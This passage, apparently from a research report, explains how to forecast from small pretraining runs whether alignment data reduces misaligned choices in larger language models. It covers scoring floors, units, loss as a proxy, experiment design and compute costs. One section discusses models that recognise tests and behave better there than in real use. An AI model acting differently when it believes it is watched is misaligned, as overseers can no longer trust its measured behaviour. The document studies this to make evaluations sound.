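| 10% | 49.5% | 45.5% | 4 points |
| 50% | 47.5% | 27.5% | 20 points |
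| 90% | 45.5% | 9.5% | 36 points |

The measured payoff grows ninefold, although the effect on the disposition is the same in every row. A developer who fitted a curve to these results would be forecasting reading comprehension instead of the disposition. Ordinary benchmarks have similar floors. Magnusson and colleagues found that several were almost useless for telling which corpus was better until the small models were trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

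When small models score near the floor on a benchmark, recording the probability they give to the correct answer, not just whether they choose it, can still reveal differences between them. On two coding benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues' small models went from being almost useless for predicting which corpus would give the better large model to giving the right prediction about 80% of the time. The method didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

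This measure could be misleading for alignment data. Documents about AI systems might make both the aligned and the misaligned answer more probable just by making the vocabulary of those answers familiar. A score based only on the aligned answer would then rise even if the model were no better aligned. Comparing the two answers' probabilities avoids this problem, but Magnusson and colleagues found that measures that also penalised wrong answers were less useful for small models on several tasks.

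Unfamiliarity with the answer format can similarly be mistaken for ignorance or misalignment. The near-zero MMLU scores in Zhao and colleagues' experiment came from models that failed to answer in the required form, regardless of what they knew about the subject. In a two-choice test that presents the options in both orders, a model that always picks the first option gets a misalignment rate of exactly 50%.

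If the alignment data includes multiple-choice questions, a small model trained on it may learn the format while the comparison model doesn't. Part of the measured benefit would then come from learning the format, and that part would disappear in larger models that could already answer in that format. The developer would wrongly conclude that alignment data works less well in large models.

### Percentage points and log-odds

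The unit of measurement can also create or hide a trend. Tice and colleagues' alignment documents helped base models slightly more on the main questions (45% to 9%) than on the held-out ones (40% to 6%) if the drop is measured in percentage points, but slightly less if it is measured relative to the starting rate.

Log-odds, or ln(p/(1 − p)) for a misalignment rate p, reverse the order:

- Main questions: ln(0.09/0.91) − ln(0.45/0.55) = −2.31 + 0.20 = −2.1
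- Held-out questions: ln(0.06/0.94) − ln(0.40/0.60) = −2.75 + 0.41 = −2.3

The documents helped more on the questions they closely matched when measured in percentage points, but more on the new questions when measured in log-odds. Neither difference is large, but a claim about how well the effect generalises shouldn't depend on the choice of unit.

The choice matters more when comparing models of different sizes, because larger models may start from lower rates. The table applies the same log-odds change of −2.1 to several hypothetical starting rates.

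| Rate without alignment data | Rate with alignment data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.9% | 39 points |
| 45% | 9.1% | 36 points |
| 20% | 3.0% | 17 points |
| 5% | 0.6% | 4 points |

As models get larger, the benefit of alignment data can appear almost to vanish when measured in percentage points but stay constant when measured in log-odds. Percentage points are still the better unit for estimating how many bad actions a deployed model would take.

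Log-odds estimates are imprecise when the misalignment rate is near zero. With 1,000 independent questions and a misalignment rate of 1%, only about 10 answers are misaligned, so the margin of error on the log-odds is about 0.6. At a rate of 45%, it is about 0.12.

### Can loss stand in for behaviour?

Since small runs can predict loss fairly well, a developer might try to forecast behaviour in two steps, from model size to loss and from loss to a test score. Gadre and colleagues did this for benchmark errors with the formula

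error = c − k × exp(−gL)

where L is the loss on web text and c, k and g are fitted constants. They predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using runs that took 20 times less compute.

The researchers chose those 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping only those on which a model of about 150 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. They warned that individual tasks can be hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 separately. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

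The two results are compatible, because averaging cancels much of the irregularity and the selection removed tasks with scores at the floor. A misalignment rate on one set of questions is more like a single task's score than an average over 17 tasks. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 92 open models, and their scores on TruthfulQA, one of the standard benchmarks closest to alignment, appeared to follow a U shape as models grew. Extrapolating from small models on the falling side of such a curve would predict the wrong direction for large ones.

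Average loss hides changes on individual tokens. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that avoids this problem by predicting accuracy from token-level losses. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of the usual logistic curves.

The main difficulty with alignment data, though, is that the training text changes. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of test text could determine which of two pretraining corpora seemed better for a question-answering task at a given loss. *LLMs on the Line: Data Determines Loss-to-Loss Scaling Laws* (2025) found that losses on different texts generally follow a shifted power law across architectures and training settings. In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues rely on loss as a guide to ability only when the pretraining data stays fixed, and they warn that changing the data breaks the relationship between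 loss and ability.

Tice and colleagues trained one model with aligned documents and another with misaligned documents. The documents had the same format and made up the same share of the pretraining data, so the two models probably had about the same loss on ordinary web text, yet their misalignment rates were 9% and 51%. A curve that predicts misalignment from web-text loss alone could not fit both results.

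### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Suppose that a model without alignment data misbehaves in 30% of real situations and a model with it in 10%, but both misbehave in only 5% of the tests they recognise. If they recognise no tests, the measured benefit is the true 20 percentage points. If they recognise 80% of tests, the measured rates are 10% and 6%, so the benefit appears to be only 4 points. Alignment data would therefore look less and less useful across a series of models that became better at recognising tests.

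Tests could also overstate the benefit of alignment data. If alignment documents describe scenarios much like those in the tests, they might teach a model to recognise tests, a possibility that OpenAI raised about its own results.

It is unclear whether larger models are better at recognizing tests. Researchers measure this recognition with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript looks more test-like to the model than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, where 0.5 is chance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that open models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored near chance, and that scores rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17, so post-training may raise a model's score more than a tenfold increase in size does.

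Another method looks for information about testing in a model's internal activity. The title of *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 15 models, suggests a regular trend, but the study left out Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no common pattern. In Gemma 2, the best score fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered in larger models.

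Test-awareness scores measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, not whether it acts on the difference. A developer can't correct a forecast for test awareness by assuming that it rises at a fixed rate with model size, and needs to check for it in each model the forecast relies on.

### Signs and checks

Each problem has a sign that a developer can look for before trusting a trend from small runs.

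| Problem | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate suits one dataset | A slightly different rate changes the winner | Tune the rate separately for each dataset |
| Too little tuning | The smallest models fall off the curve | Try more settings until the best loss stops improving |
| Rankings that change with scale | The gap between datasets narrows as models grow | Compare the datasets at several sizes |
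| Luck of the seed | Repeated runs disagree or form two groups | Repeat each condition and plot every run |
| Different tokens per parameter | The payoff after post-training changes with the length of pretraining | Vary the number of tokens at one model size |
| Floor in capability | Models with and without alignment data both score near chance | Ask factual questions about the same scenarios |
| Unfamiliar answer format | Swapping the options changes the answers, or many answers are invalid | Use both orders, count invalid answers and try another format |
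| Choice of unit | The trend differs between percentage points and log-odds | Report the rates themselves and both units |
| Loss used in place of behaviour | Models with equal loss behave differently | Test behaviour directly, with and without alignment data |
| Test awareness | Models behave better in obvious tests than in realistic ones | Vary how realistic the test looks, and measure recognition in both models |

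## How would one make and test such a forecast?

No published study appears to have fitted a law for alignment data on small models and then tested it on a larger one. Minder and colleagues came closest, with runs at two scales. The design proposed below, which nobody has run, would add more model sizes, vary the amount of alignment data, and hold back one large model to test a prediction written down in advance.

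### The main runs

The main comparisons use models with 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters. A 6.4-billion-parameter model is held back to test the forecast. All four models train on 80 tokens per parameter, about the same ratio as Tice and colleagues used. One set of runs keeps alignment data at 1% of the tokens, and another keeps it at 80 million tokens, or roughly 108,000 documents.

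| Parameters | Training tokens | Alignment tokens, fixed share | Share, fixed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8 billion | 80 million | 1% |
| 400 million | 32 billion | 320 million | 0.25% |
| 1.6 billion | 128 billion | 1.28 billion | 0.06% |
| 6.4 billion | 512 billion | 5.12 billion | 0.016% |

The two conditions are identical at the smallest size, so they can share those runs. No document should repeat, and the smaller collections should be random samples of the largest, so that they all cover the same range of lessons. Tice and colleagues have released about 7.5 million alignment documents, enough for the 5.12 billion tokens needed at the largest size.

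Each amount of alignment data appears in three placements. The learning rate stays constant between 10% and 90% of the way through training, and all the alignment data falls within that period. Early data makes up a tenth of the text between 10% and 20%, late data makes up a tenth of the text between 80% and 90%, and spread data makes up 1.25% of the text over the whole period. All three placements therefore have the same number of alignment tokens, unlike the runs in which Sam and colleagues varied the starting point. The total should include only tokens that the model learns to predict, because masking can leave two datasets of similar length with very different numbers of them, as in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. The early and late runs differ only in timing, but the spread run also has a lower density of alignment data.

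Every alignment run needs a control run trained on neutral documents from the same generator, in the same formats and of the same length, on a subject such as hospital scheduling. Minder and colleagues matched their runs closely. Their main variants, apart from the late stage, used the same documents in the same order, so the batches differed only in the added reflections or in which text counted towards the loss.

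### Separating size, training length and amount

One simple formula for the results is

s = a + b ln N + c ln D + g ln K

where s is the change in the log-odds of a misaligned choice, K is the number of alignment tokens, and a, b, c and g are fitted constants. If only the exposure count matters, c is zero. If only the share K/D matters, c equals −g. The formula can't describe a threshold, so it is a starting point rather than a likely law.

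In the main runs, D is always 80 times N, so the fixed-count runs determine only b + c, and the fixed-share runs determine only b + c + g. Subtracting the first sum from the second gives g, but these runs cannot separate b from c.

Ordinary scaling laws have the same problem, which Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analysed. If D = kN and the exponents for model size and data are equal, the two penalties in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues merge:

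A/N^a + B/(kN)^a = (A + B/k^a)/N^a

All pairs of A and B that give the same value of A + B/k^a fit equally well at ratio k but give different predictions at other ratios. In experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, designs that did not keep the ratios fixed predicted held-out losses better in 97.3% of comparisons.

The proposal therefore adds runs with 20 and 320 tokens per parameter at the two smallest sizes, with spread data at a 1% share. These runs measure c + g, which is enough to solve for all three constants. For loss, a design split evenly between those two ratios would narrowly pass the test that Kricheli and colleagues propose. The range of ratios needed for behaviour is unknown.

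### Sizes and seeds

Three sizes are too few to estimate a trend well. Canale, whose preregistered protocol covers fine-tuning, gives the standard formula for the 95% margin of error on a slope. For three sizes evenly spaced on a log scale from 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the margin is about 6.5 times the scatter of the points around the line, compared with about 1.5 times for five sizes over the same range. The proposal therefore includes models with 200 and 800 million parameters, both for spread data at the 1% share and for the matching control.

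*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) similarly recommends training more model sizes instead of several seeds at each size when predicting loss. Repeated seeds are still worthwhile here because nobody knows how much misalignment rates vary between runs or whether the runs split into groups. The proposal uses eight seeds at 100 million parameters, four at 400 million, and two at 1.6 billion. Each alignment run and its control should share a seed so that they start from the same parameters.

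### Post-training and tests

All models go through the same post-training pipeline, which includes every kind of training used in the production run, and are tested before and after it. The amount of post-training needs some thought because it could be large relative to the smallest model's pretraining. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on about 4 billion tokens, which would be half as many as that model sees in pretraining. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned on 145 million, which would be less than 2% of its pretraining tokens.

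Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0% to 60%. The models with early reflections kept their lead on values at every share, so the exact share may not matter much for those tests. Further training on chemistry was more disruptive, raising the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Replaying a small amount of safety data brought the rate back down. A short stage of unrelated training at the end would therefore be a useful extra test.

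The near test uses new scenarios like those in the documents, and the far test uses dilemmas from an independent benchmark. Each test needs its own forecast, because a benefit can grow with scale on one and stay flat on the other, as Minder and colleagues found.

Small models also need careful scoring. When asked to answer with a letter, Minder and colleagues' post-trained models chose the first option about 95% of the time, whatever it contained. To cancel any fixed preference for a position, they instead recorded the log-probability of each letter, rotated the options through every position, and added up the results for each option. The checks for reading comprehension, answer format and test awareness also apply.

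### What it would cost

Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 H100-hours for one run with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. If GPU-hours are proportional to parameters times tokens, a run takes about 5.3 GPU-hours per billion parameters per billion tokens. This rule predicts roughly 900 and 7,900 hours for the two scales Minder and colleagues used. Their actual figures were 790 and 6,300 hours on GH200 chips, so the rule seems accurate to within about 25%. It may underestimate the hours for the smallest runs, which often use the hardware less efficiently.

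The full design in the table includes training runs for every combination of amount, placement and document type at each main size. The reduced design drops most combinations at the two largest sizes.

| Part of the study | Hours per run | Runs, full | Hours, full | Runs, reduced | Hours, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 4 | 48 | 200 | 48 | 200 |
| 400 million | 67 | 48 | 3,200 | 48 | 3,200 |
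| 1.6 billion | 1,080 | 24 | 25,900 | 10 | 10,800 |
| 6.4 billion | 17,300 | 12 | 207,200 | 2 | 34,500 |
| 200 and 800 million | 17 and 270 | 8 | 1,100 | 8 | 1,100 |
| Other token ratios | 1 to 270 | 48 | 2,600 | 48 | 2,600 |
| Total | | 188 | 240,000 | 164 | 52,500 |

The reduced design costs about as much as 2.6 of Tice and colleagues' runs, and two thirds of that goes to the final test.

These figures leave out post-training, data generation and tuning. Generating data can take a lot of compute. Minder and colleagues used about 13,000 GPU-hours to write their reflections, twice as many as it took to pretrain one of their larger models. Tuning takes little compute by comparison if it happens at the smallest size. Even a search over 256 settings, as in the work of Lourie and colleagues, would take only as much compute at 100 million parameters as one run at 1.6 billion. However, Lourie and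 colleagues suggest that research on data probably needs different techniques from their own, which hold the data fixed.

### What to drop first

The early and late neutral controls at 1.6 billion parameters should be cut first, because the 400-million-parameter runs already show whether the position of neutral documents matters. The early and late fixed-count runs at 1.6 billion should be cut next. That leaves five combinations at that size: the fixed share in all three placements, the fixed count spread out, and one neutral control. At 6.4 billion, only the spread fixed-share run and its control remain. If there is money for one more run at 6.4 billion, it should be the fixed-count run, since otherwise share and count can be compared only up to 1.6 billion.

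The experiment has to keep the held-back model, and it has to keep the neutral control for the spread data at every size. A developer who doesn't have the compute to train a model with 6.4 billion parameters could hold back the 1.6-billion-parameter model instead and fit the formula to the four smaller sizes. With two pairs of runs for the test, that version takes about 11,500 hours, a little over half as many as one run by Tice and colleagues. It would test the forecast at a much smaller scale.

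### Using existing checkpoints

Training a finished 6.9-billion-parameter model on another 1 billion tokens takes about 36 hours, so a developer could try hundreds of variations with the compute needed for one full run. In much of the experiment, these short runs can replace runs that add alignment data late in pretraining. They are also well suited to comparing document collections, many different amounts of alignment data, and kinds of post-training.

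Existing models can also provide a series of sizes. Canale recommends the Pythia family because its 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same data in the same order. Most finished models ended training with a learning rate near zero, so training them further requires raising it again. Minder and colleagues avoided this by resuming from a checkpoint saved before the rate's final decay, and they have released their pretraining checkpoints.

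Short late-stage runs can't show the effect of adding alignment data early or spreading it across pretraining. Minder and colleagues, for example, found a benefit on the dilemmas only when the reflections had started early. Repeating the late stage with different seeds also doesn't capture the variation between full pretraining runs, because every run starts from the same checkpoint.

### An example with two curves

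All the data in this example is invented. Suppose that spread alignment data at a 1% share changes the log-odds of a misaligned choice by −0.6 at 100 million parameters, −0.9 at 400 million and −1.2 at 1.6 billion. Let x be 1, 2 and 3 for these sizes, so that x rises by 1 each time the model becomes four times larger. A straight line fits exactly:

s = −0.6 − 0.3(x − 1)

A curve that levels off at −1.5 fits almost as well:

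s = −1.5(1 − e^(−x/2))

Adding a shift to the control model's log-odds of misalignment gives the new log-odds, which can then be converted to a misalignment rate. The table assumes that the control chooses the misaligned action 45% of the time at every size, which is a log-odds of −0.20.

| Parameters | Shift, line | Shift, curve | Misaligned choices, line | Misaligned choices, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
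| 100 million | −0.60 | −0.59 | 31% | 31% |
| 400 million | −0.90 | −0.95 | 25% | 24% |
| 1.6 billion | −1.20 | −1.17 | 20% | 20% |
| 6.4 billion | −1.50 | −1.30 | 15% | 18% |
| 70 billion | −2.02 | −1.41 | 10% | 17% |

The line and the curve give predictions that differ by at most about 1 percentage point at the three small sizes. At 70 billion parameters, the curve predicts about 70% more misaligned choices than the line.

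Suppose the shift measured from one pair of runs, alignment and control, has a standard deviation of 0.15 between seeds, roughly what a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in each run's misalignment rate would produce. The line implies that the shift grows by the same amount at each step in size. The curve implies growth of 0.36 at the first step and 0.22 at the second, a difference of 0.14. With one pair of runs per size, the measured difference in growth has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √6, or 0.37, so noise could easily hide a real levelling off or produce a false one. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.07, half the difference the curve implies, would take 28 pairs at each size and about 64,000 hours.

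Adding a new size might help more, and the next table compares four options.

| Added size | Gap between line and curve | Hours for one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 800 million | 0.02 | 540 |
| 6.4 billion | 0.20 | 34,500 |
| 25.6 billion | 0.42 | 553,000 |

A model between the existing sizes is almost useless for this purpose. The 25-million-parameter model takes little compute to train, but it may score at chance with or without alignment data. The predicted gap between the two scores also depends on an arbitrary choice, since the curve starts from zero at that size.

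The best option is therefore 6.4 billion parameters. Even at that size, the gap of 0.20 is only slightly larger than the noise in one pair of runs. A developer would need three pairs to make the gap more than twice the noise, even ignoring the uncertainty in fitting the curves. A developer who can run only one pair should report both forecasts for 70 billion parameters, 10% and 17%.

*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of choice. The method keeps several plausible fits, estimates how much each possible run would reduce the uncertainty at the target size, and divides that estimate by a power of the compute the run needs. On existing scaling-law datasets, it often came close to the accuracy of fitting all the runs while using about 10% of the compute. But it assumes that the chosen formula holds at every size, so in this example it would probably favour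 the 25-million-parameter run. Before using the method, a developer would need to exclude sizes that fail the comprehension checks.

The forecast rates of 10% and 17% also depend on the control model's rate. If the control chose the misaligned action only 20% of the time at 70 billion parameters, the same shifts would give rates of 3% and 6%, so the developer also needs to forecast the control's rate.

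### Reporting the forecast

The developer should publish the prediction, the fitting code and the test questions before training the held-back pair. The prediction needs an interval that reflects variation between model sizes as well as between seeds. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) estimates this uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the results 1,000 times, refits the line each time, and keeps the middle 95% of the fits. The interval for a new pair of runs must also include that pair's own seed noise.

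The report should include at least three formulas: a straight line, a curve that levels off, and the assumption that the shift stays the same as in the largest fitted model. Comparing them on randomly chosen runs isn't enough because that mostly tests predictions between known points, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. When that study held out the runs with the most compute, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula overestimated the loss and had a wider interval than two more flexible formulas. A developer can rehearse the forecast by fitting each formula to models with up to 800 million parameters and predicting the results at 1.6 billion.

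The report should also state how far the forecast extrapolates. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how far a scaling law can be extrapolated. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* found that, in the Pythia family, loss could still be predicted reliably for a model 34 times larger, but there is no such evidence for behaviour. A cautious rule is to extrapolate by no larger a factor than the test did. A successful prediction from 1.6 to 6.4 billion parameters covers a factor of four, so it would support a forecast from 6.4 billion to about 26 billion, but not to 70 billion.

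The published data should include every run, even failed ones. Only 28 of the 51 papers in the survey described how they fitted their curves, and only 17 released their scores or checkpoints.

The following results should count as failures, and the developer should say so in advance:

- The measured shift falls outside the 95% interval, even if it has the right sign.
- The interval is so wide that it includes no benefit at all.
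- Assuming no change from the largest fitted model would have given a closer prediction.
- The forecast succeeds on the near test but not on the far one, in which case it has failed for behaviour outside the documents' scenarios.

In the invented example, with eight, four and two pairs of runs at the three small sizes, the line predicts a shift of −1.5 for one pair at 6.4 billion parameters, with an interval from −1.91 to −1.09. A measured shift of −0.9 would fall outside the interval and refute the prediction. A shift of −1.3 would fall inside it, but the line would still fail because the unchanged value of −1.2 would be closer to the measurement than −1.5.
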